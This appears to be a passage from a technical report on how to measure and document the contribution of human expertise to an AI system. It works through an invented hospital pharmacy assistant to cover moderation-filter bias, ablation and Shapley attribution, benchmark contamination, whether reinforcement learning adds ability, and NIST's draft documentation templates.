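A filter can also make more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on dialect. In 2019 research, classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to apply the label after researchers told them the likely dialect, so some of the bias came from the annotation. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate this dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. These findings concern older classifiers, but newer ones can be trained on the same labels.

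Bias in training data filters is harder to detect than bias in refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. A model trained on the remaining text may understand speakers of this dialect less well without refusing their questions, so counting refusals would not reveal the problem.

The language of a question also affects whether it is blocked or refused. Only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not tested it rigorously in those languages. Recent results for medical questions are better. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures cover only refusals by the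 models, and an operator's own filter may do worse. The pharmacy could have staff who speak different first languages phrase the same questions in their own way, then compare how often the filter blocks each version.

### What to record about moderation

NIST leaves moderation out of the model details it suggests documenting, so the pharmacy should give its filter a separate entry:

| Item | Example entry |
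|---|---|
| Policy version | Version 5, in force since 2 November 2026, with the reason for each change |
| Annotators' guidance | The full instructions and examples, the annotators' specialties, and how often they agreed in each category |
| Threshold | 0.6 for answers that could harm a patient; approved by the chief pharmacist after a test on 200 questions |
| Block rate in November 2026 | 780 of 4,100 questions (19%), also listed by topic and ward |
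| Appeals and reversals | Nurses appealed against 95 blocks, and a pharmacist reversed 61 |

Nurses mostly appeal when they are confident that the filter made a mistake, so the 64% reversal rate doesn't measure the error rate for all blocks. To estimate that rate, a pharmacist has to read a random sample of blocked questions. Nobody appeals against a harmful answer that the filter let through, so the pharmacist should sample the unblocked answers as well.

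Users can appeal only if they know that a filter has acted. When Fable 5 launched, users could not see that it restricted help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic later apologised and made the restriction visible, according to Fortune (2026). The hospital's assistant should tell the nurse when an answer has been withheld, and the log should record whether the model, a rule or the filter withheld it. Whenever the policy or threshold changes, the pharmacists should repeat the test and record the accuracy and coverage under the new version number.

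## Measuring how much each human input contributes

Without a filter, the pharmacy assistant answers 74% of the 200 test questions correctly. That score doesn't show how much the base model, the sample answers and the documents each contributed, or how the assistant would handle a question nobody had prepared it for.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at particular tasks is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data, and the score then hides how well the system generalises. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. ARC Prize cites the same problem with measuring skill as the reason for its tests, which are made of unfamiliar puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such tests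 may only measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect Chollet's point that built-in knowledge and training data can produce skill.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made the related complaint that researchers often change several things at once and report a better result without testing which change produced it. Sometimes a single change produced the whole improvement. In one case they cite, a series of published improvements came from better-chosen training settings, not from the new network designs credited with them. With equally good settings, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. The Siemens study left a similar question open.

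As long as a hospital keeps using the same system for the same kind of question, a buyer can reasonably argue that it doesn't matter whether a dose came from the model or from a pharmacist's table. The nurse needs the right dose, and its source makes no difference to the patient.

An overall accuracy score is less useful once something changes. If the hospital opens a children's ward and most of the assistant's accuracy comes from protocols for adults, its 74% score won't carry over to the new ward. If the licence for a drug reference expires, the pharmacy will want to know how much accuracy the assistant would lose without it. And if one supplier demonstrates its model with a carefully prepared document collection while a competitor demonstrates a model on its own, the hospital can't tell from the two scores which model to license.

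### Removing an input

In an ablation, someone removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the change in performance. Suppose the hospital tests four versions of its assistant on the same 200 questions:

| | No retrieval | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tuning** | 50% (100 right) | 70% (140 right) |
| **Fine-tuning** | 60% (120 right) | 74% (148 right) |

Fine-tuning on the pharmacists' sample answers adds 10 points to the plain model but only 4 to a model that already has retrieval. Retrieval adds 20 points to the plain model and 14 to the fine-tuned one. The contribution of the sample answers therefore has at least two correct values, 10 points without retrieval and 4 points with it.

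The figures differ because both inputs correct some of the same answers. Suppose that neither input makes a correct answer wrong, and that no question needs both. Then only fine-tuning corrects 8 of the wrong answers, only retrieval corrects 28, and either one corrects the other 12. Whichever input the hospital adds first gets the credit for those 12.

One way to settle this is to average over the possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. With two inputs there are two orders:

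fine-tuning: (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 points

retrieval: (20 + 14) / 2 = 17 points

In terms of questions, each input gets the ones that only it can fix, plus half of the 12 that either can fix. With more inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every combination S of the other inputs, including the empty one. n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v is the score. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

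Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which is 24 points here. The simpler measures give different totals. Adding each input separately to the plain model raises the score by 10 and 20 points, a total of 30, and removing each separately from the full system lowers it by 4 and 14 points, a total of 18.

However, splitting the overlap equally is a convention, and it doesn't suit every decision. A pharmacy that wants to know what it would lose by ending fine-tuning needs the 4, not the 7. A pharmacy that has neither input and can afford only one should compare the 10 with the 20. Publishing all four scores is therefore better, because readers can work out any of these figures from them.

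The result also depends on what replaces the removed input. Suppose the hospital replaces the pharmacists' sample answers with the same number of answers written by a general model, and the score drops from 74% to 73%. Fine-tuning still adds 4 points to retrieval, but only 1 of them depends on having pharmacists write the answers. That 1 point may be more relevant to a record of human domain knowledge. The control models in *MERLIN-DDx* served a similar purpose.

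A contribution measured on one model may not hold for another. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) describes experiments that gave two kinds of neural network about 100 definitions of chemical structures that people had selected. One network improved on 71 of 73 data sets and the other on 63. In an older toxicology study that the paper cites, researchers gave two systems the same knowledge in stages, and one stage improved the first system but impaired the second. If the hospital changes its model, it should measure the contributions again.

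### Five inputs and a small test

Suppose the assistant has five human inputs: sample answers, comparisons, documents, business rules and a filter. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 versions to test. The hospital needs only four trained models, because only the sample answers and comparisons change the model's parameters. But it would still have to mark 200 answers for each version, or 6,400 in total, and with ten inputs there would be 1,024 versions.

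Most developers who run ablations therefore remove one input at a time from the full system, which takes six tests for five inputs. This method can badly underestimate the contribution of inputs that overlap. If a dose appears in both the sample answers and the protocol, removing either one may change nothing, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. The hospital should also test the system with both removed.

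Two other shortcuts give a fuller picture. The hospital could estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the inputs. Or it could test 16 of the 32 versions, chosen by a standard statistical design, and estimate the average effect of each input and how each pair interacts. The second shortcut works as long as combinations of three or more inputs have no important effects of their own.

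The hospital must also measure all five inputs with the same score, because a filter can raise accuracy on the questions the system answers but lower it across all questions.

With 200 questions, small contributions are hard to tell from chance. The 4 points that fine-tuning adds to retrieval amount to only 8 questions. Fine-tuning usually fixes some answers and spoils others. If it fixed 18 and spoiled 10, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. If it fixed 8 and spoiled none, the totals would be the same, but the evidence for a real gain would be much stronger. The hospital should therefore keep the result for each question.

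*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one given additional training before fine-tuning. After both went through 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the ordinary model's score on a test of computer tasks had fallen from 46.1% to 39.3%, while the other model's had held steady. The paper rightly cautions that the fall amounts to six tasks out of 89, and that one short run can't show whether the additional training increases what reinforcement learning can achieve.

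Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding why a system works, and recommend studying errors too. They cite a finding that removing parts of a model wouldn't have revealed. Researchers read the questions in a reading comprehension test and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of them. Only 2% required more than one sentence, and the rest were ambiguous or faulty.

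### Adding RLHF while retrieval stays the same

*CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) tested several inputs to software that drafts data-sharing agreements. The study started with ordinary retrieval and added two kinds of structured knowledge. One was an ontology, a formal list of the concepts and parts of such an agreement. The other was a knowledge graph of obligations, such as a recipient's duty to set a retention period. Software built most of the ontology and the graph from policy documents, and people defined and checked the ontology's structure.

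They tested retrieval with neither addition, with each alone and with both, so it is possible to calculate the effect of order. The table gives the percentage of required clauses that the drafts covered, in three of the nine combinations of model and field:

| | Neither | Ontology | Graph | Both | Ontology adds (first / second) | Graph adds (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, finance | 71.07 | 71.07 | 74.53 | 78.07 | 0 / 3.54 | 3.46 / 7.00 |
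| Llama-3.1-8B, education | 76.30 | 80.70 | 81.57 | 81.57 | 4.40 / 0 | 5.27 / 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B, finance | 74.57 | 74.57 | 78.07 | 74.57 | 0 / −3.50 | 3.50 / 0 |

With the smallest model, the ontology and the graph each helped more when the other was present. In education their gains overlapped, much like those of fine-tuning and retrieval in the pharmacy. With Mistral-7B, adding the ontology cancelled the graph's gain. These patterns may be partly noise, since the automatic check of clauses differed from people's assessments by 2.63 points on average. Still, anyone who had tested the ontology only on its own in finance would have concluded that it was useless, which could have been a mistake for one of these two models.

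The researchers then added RLHF and left retrieval unchanged. Domain experts rated sections of the drafts from 0 to 1, and the model learned from these ratings to rewrite sections. The researchers measured reliability, a score that gives 70% of the weight to compliance and 30% to similarity to a reference agreement. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Retrieval | Health | Finance | Education |
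|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.1% | −1.7% | −1.0% |
| With ontology | +3.8% | −1.5% | +3.7% |
| With graph | +5.0% | +0.4% | −3.8% |
| With both | +0.8% | −5.8% | −1.7% |

Reliability rose in five cases and fell in seven, and the average change was close to zero. With ordinary retrieval, every change was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The paper states that RLHF didn't alter how the retrieval methods compared, but in its finance results, retrieval with both additions had the highest score of the four before RLHF and the lowest after it.

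RLHF didn't reliably fill gaps in the drafts, which makes sense because an expert's rating can mark a section as poor but can't supply an obligation that the search missed. These figures may understate the value of the experts' work, because the researchers meant it to improve readability, which the reliability score doesn't measure.

### Training on the test task

Comparing models from different developers is harder, because a hospital can't remove what a developer put into the base model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) get around this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by giving every model the same extra training before comparing them.

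"Training on the test task" means using knowledge of how a test works when preparing a model for it. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the general training data, or choose the mix of text that gives the best test scores. This breaks no rule, unlike copying the test's questions. It also lets people add knowledge to what looks like an ordinary base model.

The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted the formula

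A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used to train the base model, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

| | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
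| Newer models, after all models received the same task training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with task training, compared with the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups, after both received further task training | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The task training consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and about 600,000 mathematics problems. The last two rows show a check on the method, in which the researchers deliberately gave some older models an advantage that looked much like the newer models' lead, then removed it by training both groups further.

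They also have evidence that memorised test questions weren't the main cause. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when each model had to judge how likely each answer was to follow the question. A large lead appeared when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

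Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after the extra training, so it did not simply make all models alike. But the adjusted score isn't the right one for every buyer. If the hospital plans to fine-tune whichever model it licenses, it should compare the candidates after fine-tuning each on the same sample answers. If it will use the model as supplied, the supplier's extra training is part of what it is paying for.

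### Test contamination

Contamination occurs when information from the test reaches the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three ways this can happen, and a pharmacy could easily encounter all of them. Training and test questions may share a source, such as the same pharmacist. They may be near copies, like the questions about crushing morphine and oxycodone tablets. Developers may also test the system repeatedly on the same questions and keep whatever changes raise the score, which lets information from the test shape the system even if no test question enters the training data.

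Repeated testing is a particular danger in ablation studies. If the hospital tries 32 versions on its 200 questions and keeps the best one, some of that version's lead will be luck, because a score of 74% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. The pharmacists should run ablations on a separate set of questions and save the 200 for a final test of the version they choose.

Searching for copied text misses paraphrases. Training on reworded test questions might even improve a model's answers to the test's other questions, and research on *soft contamination* examines this effect. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of tests, looking for exact copies, near copies and matches in meaning. The report on the check lists the tests and the part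 of each item compared, so readers can see, for instance, that the check left out the reference answers and therefore looked only for leaked questions.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks, as in mathematics and programming, teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. If it only makes them more reliable, most of the knowledge comes from the general training text.

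Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by giving each many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

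1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. In 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 99.4% chance of solving that problem at least once. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and the other never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but it can solve only one of the two problems, however often it tries.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with a right-or-wrong signal did better on one attempt in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that a base model answered correctly, the researchers found at least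 one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the results at every number of attempts, so a teacher model's solutions can add something that a right-or-wrong signal does not.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a trained model solved 29 problems that its base model had got wrong at first. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 64 attempts.

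In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from and split each gain into three parts. The first is finishing, which means reaching an answer before the length limit. The second is reliability, which means being right once finished. The third is reach, which covers problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus problems that the trained model finished eight times and got wrong every time but the starting model got right.

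As in the pharmacy example, the split between finishing and reliability depends on which change is counted first. Suppose a model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 68%. Yang's formula assigns 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5 points to finishing and 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5 to reliability. The other order assigns 24 points to finishing and 4 to reliability.

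In four of the 20 cases, the starting model often hit the length limit used in training. On physics problems, those four models gained 7.8 points on average from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. The other 16 gained 0.2 from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5% of those apparent discoveries.

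Yang's definition makes reach somewhat hard to demonstrate, since it excludes any problem on which the starting model hit its length limit even once in eight attempts. But this exclusion probably doesn't hide much new knowledge. When Yang gave the starting models a far higher limit, they solved most of the problems that had seemed to need training.

There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability under the right conditions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to base models that were still in general training, and results improved whether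 the models had one attempt or 32. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites ProRL, a longer training run in which a model kept learning to solve more problems on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others.

Differences in what the base model could already do can reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never produces a correct solution, and it can add little if the model already solves nearly everything given enough attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when general training had barely covered the task and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), frequent and accurate rewards can also teach behaviour that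 the base model almost never shows.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between a base model having the individual skills a solution needs and having some chance of combining them. In experiments with three small models, some had mastered every skill but learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on how to combine the skills made large gains possible. An ablation could misjudge human input in such cases, because worked examples might add little on their own and reinforcement learning might add nothing without them, yet the two together could add a great deal.

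Reinforcement learning on mathematics has mostly made open models of up to 32 billion parameters more reliable. That may not hold for the strongest models, whose developers train them on a much larger scale and generally don't release the base models that outsiders would need for a comparison. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem is also less informative when the problem is harder. As Qu notes, a solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts and one that turns up once in five both count as existing ability. Greater reliability is useful whether or not the ability is new, because a nurse gets only one answer. But a developer that reports only a higher single-attempt score hasn't shown that the people who wrote the problems taught the model anything new.

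### Human guidance in two mathematical results

Human input to a single discovery is even harder to measure, as two results from autumn 2026 show. In October, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Anthropic's algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to the company, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

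On 2 December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects called class groups. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

The two descriptions aren't comparable, so they don't show that Claude worked alone or that Gemini needed help. Anthropic's description covers the discovery of the core algorithm but leaves open who chose the problem, set up the run and turned the algorithm into a finished paper. "Guided" could mean that Pagano picked a promising case and left the agents to it, or that he supplied the decisive idea. Computer checks can confirm that a proof is correct, but they can't show who contributed which idea.

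To make such descriptions comparable, a record would have to answer the same questions for both results:

| Stage | What the record should state |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Who chose it and why, and how many other problems the system tried without success |
| Starting the work | The full instructions, including any suggested method or source |
| During the work | Every message from a person, and whether it corrected an error, chose between approaches or added an idea |
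| Selecting the result | The number of attempts, and who or what picked the successful one |
| Finishing | Who filled gaps, checked the argument and wrote the paper |
| Earlier training | Whether mathematicians wrote solutions or criteria for this area of mathematics |

The number of attempts matters as much here as in the dispute over reinforcement learning. A person who looks through a thousand failed proofs and recognises the one promising idea has contributed expert judgement without suggesting a single step. So has someone who knows which open problems are likely to be solvable.

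With this information, a developer could also run an ablation by giving the same agents the same problem several times without the mathematician's messages and counting how often they succeed. The developer would have to use a model trained before the proof came out and cut off its internet access, because otherwise the agents might find the answer. If they succeeded about as often as with the messages, the guidance probably did little more than save time. If they never succeeded, the next step would be to restore the messages one at a time.

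## What a record of human input should contain

Suppose the hospital reports that its pharmacists' sample answers add 4 points to the assistant's score. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know who wrote the answers, what instructions they followed and which model the hospital tested. In MS-2.5-002, NIST asks for the extent of human domain knowledge used but doesn't supply a form for recording it, though there are plenty to borrow from. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 22 studies with evidence on how such documentation works in practice.

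### What existing formats capture

The best-known format for documenting data is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It lists questions for a dataset's makers to answer, including who collected and labelled the material. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language datasets. These include the backgrounds of the people who wrote and annotated the text. CrowdWorkSheets followed in 2022 and focuses on annotation, including how the makers chose annotators, what they told them and how they handled disagreement among them.

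In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short descriptions of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. That year, researchers at IBM also proposed FactSheets, which a supplier fills in for an AI service. Reward Reports are for systems that learn from a reward. Designers explain in the report what they chose to reward and why, and update it as the system changes.

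Casper and colleagues listed details of RLHF that developers should disclose to the public or to auditors. These include how a developer selected and trained its evaluators, how it chose the examples they judged, how consistent the evaluators were, and whether the reward model treated their disagreements as noise.

| Format | Human input it captures best | What the pharmacy would still be missing |
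|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Sample answers, comparisons and labels, with the people who produced them | Business rules and system instructions |
| Data statements | The backgrounds of writers and annotators | Business rules and system instructions |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Comparisons, grades and labels, with the instructions for them | Documents and business rules |
| Model cards | Little beyond a summary of the training data | Who added what |
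| FactSheets | Training data, as one part of a service | The people who supplied the knowledge |
| Reward Reports | The choice of what to reward, including rubrics | Documents and business rules |
| The RLHF list | Comparisons and how the developer used them | Everything outside RLHF |
| Knowledge Cards | An expert's reasoning about one concept | Sample answers, comparisons and tacit judgement |

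Even the broader formats have little space for describing the people who contributed to a system. *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (Piorkowski, González and colleagues, 2020) used FactSheets with 15 sections, from the model's purpose to its explainability. A developer could mention expert annotators under training data, but none of the section headings would prompt them to do so.

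*Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) introduces the newest format in the table. Each card covers one narrow concept, such as one way a machine can fail. It records the things involved, the relationships between them, the reasoning, the source of each claim and the conditions under which the reasoning stops applying. A domain expert has to approve the card before anyone treats it as authoritative. In the main example, a card helps an AI agent decide whether vibration in a wind turbine means a bearing is wearing out. If someone greased the bearing in the previous 48 hours, the card no longer applies, and the agent passes the decision to a person.

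The pharmacy could use such a card for enoxaparin in patients with poor kidney function. The card would list the dose, the protocol it came from, the pharmacist who approved it and the patients it doesn't cover. The last item is especially useful because protocols often omit their limits.

There is little evidence yet that the cards improve decisions. Ferreira has built only initial prototypes, in energy and pharmaceuticals, and works for the company that publishes the format. The cards suit knowledge an expert can put into words, but a pharmacist's 2,400 choices between pairs of answers wouldn't fit on one.

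### NIST's draft templates

NIST is working on a common format. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains draft templates for describing datasets and models to the public. NIST published the draft in July 2026 as AI 300-1, and using the templates is voluntary.

The basic templates have seven broad fields for a dataset and eight for a model. Only one field in each is compulsory, the one that identifies the dataset or model. The draft's default profiles divide these fields into more specific ones, several of which concern human input:

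| Field in the default profiles | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | How people annotated the data, including their guidelines | Recommended |
| Annotators | The annotators' role, and the method for handling agreement between them | Recommended |
| Synthetic data | How the developer generated it, and its share of the dataset | Recommended if there is any |
| Dataset size | The number of items | Optional |
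| Training dataset | A separate entry for each use of a dataset | Recommended |
| Point of use in training | The training stage, such as fine-tuning or RLHF | Recommended if training had several stages |
| Lineage | Earlier models from which the developer derived this one, for example by distillation | Optional |

The field for the training stage is particularly useful because readers can see from it when one group of people has influenced the model twice. If the same pharmacists produced the hospital's sample answers and comparisons, the hospital would still list the answers under fine-tuning and the comparisons under preference training.

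The field for annotators is weaker. It covers their role and agreement but not their qualifications, so a developer could fill it in properly without revealing whether the annotators were pharmacists or students. The profile also doesn't make clear where to record a pharmacist who wrote answers from scratch, since it has separate fields for a dataset's creators, sources and annotators. A developer can leave out every recommended field and still claim to follow the profile.

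Because lineage is optional, a record could omit the doctors whose knowledge reached MedPsy through its teacher model. A hospital that adopts the profile should require both lineage and qualifications. The draft lets any organisation write its own profile with extra fields and stricter requirements.

### What the draft leaves out

Amironesei and Dunietz define an AI dataset as one intended for training or evaluating a model or system. A retrieval collection appears to fall outside this definition, because the assistant searches it while answering a nurse and is not trained or evaluated on it. A hospital could still use the dataset template to document it.

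They define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes system instructions, business rules and any filter that checks the model's answers. However, a filter is often a classifier, which is itself a model and could have its own record. The hospital could use that record to describe the labels that trained its filter, but the threshold and the share of answers withheld depend on how the hospital uses the filter.

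The gap is serious for the pharmacy because a record that strictly followed the draft's definitions would cover the sample answers but omit the documents. Removing the documents lowers the assistant's score by 14 points, compared with 4 points for removing the sample answers.

The topic NIST originally selected allowed for documenting whole systems, but the agency left them out. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) acknowledged substantial interest in documenting them but said that this would raise many further questions, such as how models interact and how to describe systems with different goals. NIST considered the subject too little studied to standardise yet and called it a natural extension for later. In the 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz add that they have found no principled way to include some components, such as filters, and exclude others.

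The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, objected to the outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. It said researchers had already proposed several frameworks for documenting systems, and asked NIST to make clear it would return to the subject. CDT also wanted the standard to distinguish data for general training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and developers to disclose any overlap between training and test data.

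A review of 37 frameworks by Winecoff and Bogen, who both worked at CDT, gives some support to each side. Eight of the frameworks mainly concern systems, so there is something to build on. But NIST is right that the evidence is thin. None of these eight proposals came with a study of practitioners using it, whereas seven of the proposals for data or models did. IBM's researchers later tested FactSheets with model builders, but only on descriptions of single models.

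That is a good reason not to set detailed requirements for systems, but a weaker reason to have no template at all. NIST could start with a short list of components outside the model, each with an owner, a version and a description. The list would not require a theory of how the components interact, and readers would at least learn from it that the pharmacy's documents and rules exist.

The July draft meets some of CDT's requests. It has a field for the stage at which each dataset was used, but no separate field for overlap between training and test data, which the pharmacy would need for its 200 questions. The draft leaves systems to "future work", though NIST also asked reviewers how to cover more components without taking on entire systems. NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and described the next revision as "possibly final" on its project page. It then plans to submit the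 document to a standards body, where the document may change again.

### A completed record for the pharmacy assistant

The hospital doesn't have to wait for a standard. It can combine the most useful fields from these formats in one record, with a row for each human input. The entries below are invented, like the assistant, but they use the test results and versions from the earlier examples. The first half covers where each input came from:

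| Human input | Source and qualifications | Instructions | Amount | Date and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | Six pharmacists, with specialties listed by topic | Writing guide, version 3 | 900 answers; a second pharmacist checked 300 | June 2026, set 2 |
| Comparisons | Eleven pharmacists, judging questions they had not asked | Comparison guide, version 2, and messages about hard cases | 2,400 pairs; at least two people judged 400 of them | July 2026, set 1 |
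| Rubrics | Two senior pharmacists | Scoring guide, version 1 | 120 rubrics with 610 criteria | August 2026, set 1 |
| Documents | Authors named in each protocol; one pharmacist selects them | Current formulary and approved protocols only | 340 documents | 2 November 2026, version 14 |
| System instructions | One pharmacist and one programmer | None | 450 words | 5 October 2026, version 9 |
| Children's dosing rule | Senior children's pharmacist | Checklist for new rules | One rule and a dose table; used for 310 questions in November | 12 October 2026, version 4 |
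| Moderation filter | Four pharmacists, with specialties listed | Moderation policy, version 5, with examples | 5,000 labelled answers | 2 November 2026, policy version 5 |
| Developer's post-training | Unknown to the hospital | Unknown | Unknown | The developer's model version |

The second half covers who is in charge of each input, what it achieved and where it may fail:

| Human input | Owner | Measured contribution | Known limits |
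|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | Education pharmacist | 4 points with retrieval, 10 without; only 1 of the 4 depends on having pharmacists write them | Nothing on newborns or cancer medicines |
| Comparisons | Deputy chief pharmacist | Not measured | Three of eleven pharmacists disagreed about missed tablets |
| Rubrics | Deputy chief pharmacist | Not measured | Few criteria penalise false statements |
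| Documents | Pharmacist who selects them | 14 points with sample answers, 20 without | No manufacturers' leaflets; nothing that staff know but haven't written down |
| System instructions | Head of pharmacy IT | Not measured | The model sometimes ignores them |
| Children's dosing rule | Senior children's pharmacist | Not measured; the tests ran without it | Depends on the model to read the child's weight correctly |
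| Moderation filter | Chief pharmacist | Accuracy among answered questions rose from 74% to 86%; right answers to all questions fell from 74% to 69% | Not yet tested on requests that it should block |
| Developer's post-training | The developer | The hospital can't measure it | May contain errors that the hospital can't trace |

Every measured contribution should link to the test behind it, with the date, the model version and the result for each question.

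The hospital hasn't measured four of the seven inputs it controls, and it should leave those entries as "Not measured" until it runs the tests. Readers can then see that the comparisons, for example, might be useless or even harmful, which a guess such as "moderate contribution" would hide.

The last row is nearly empty, but it still belongs in the record. If it were left out, a reader might assume that the hospital's pharmacists had supplied all the human knowledge in the assistant.

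### What "extent" can mean

The record contains several possible answers to NIST's question about the extent of human knowledge. Suppose the pharmacists spent 300 hours on the sample answers and 100 hours on selecting and tidying the documents:

| Measure | Sample answers | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 300 | 100 |
| Number of items | 900 | 340 |
| Share of data | 100% of the hospital's fine-tuning set | 100% of the retrieval collection |
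| Points lost when the hospital removes them | 4 | 14 |

The hospital spent three times as many hours on the sample answers as on the documents, but the documents contributed more than three times as much to the score. Both figures are correct, because hours measure the hospital's effort and the score measures the result.

Items are even harder to compare, because one document may contain a single dose and another eighty pages of protocols. Counting is more useful within one kind of input, for example to show that the hospital has 40 sample answers about antibiotics and none about newborns.

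A reported share of human input is meaningful only if the record states what it is a share of. The pharmacists wrote all the answers in the hospital's fine-tuning set. If each of the 900 answers has 60 tokens, they total 54,000 tokens. If the developer trained the base model on 10 trillion tokens, the answers make up about five billionths of all the text the model learned from. The hospital could truthfully report the pharmacists' share as either 100% or practically zero.

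The effect on the score comes closest to NIST's wording about improving performance, but it depends on which accuracy figure is used. The filter raises one by 12 points and lowers another by 5. The score also gives every question the same weight, whether a mistake would delay a dose or kill a patient. If few of the 200 questions concern children, removing the children's dosing rule might hardly change the score, although the rule prevents some of the worst possible errors.

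It helps to report how often a rule like this affects real answers. The children's dosing rule applied to 310 of the 4,100 questions that staff asked in November, or about 8%. This figure measures how widely the hospital relies on the rule, not whether the rule improved the answers.

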